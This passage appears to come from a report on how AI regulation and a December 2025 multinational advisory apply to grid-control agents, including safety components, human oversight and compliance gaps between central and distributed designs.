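It isn't always obvious which agents the Act covers. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which should leave out relays and many simple bidding agents. The preamble also describes a safety component as something that protects the infrastructure or people but isn't needed for the system to function. A learned program that disconnects lines to prevent damage seems to fit that description. A program that schedules power stations at the lowest cost is a less certain case.

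In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The document is not legally binding. In it, the agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, have a good reason for using it, test and govern it, and keep people in charge with a safe fallback. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

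Neither document sets separate requirements for central and distributed designs, but the same requirements affect the two differently. A utility with one central controller has one system to document and one set of logs to keep. With agents from ten suppliers, ten companies may each have to show that their own product complies, and this wouldn't show that the agents are safe together. The Act's duties for professional users also don't apply to a household that runs a charging agent for private purposes. The grid operator would have to cover both gaps through its conditions for connecting to the network.
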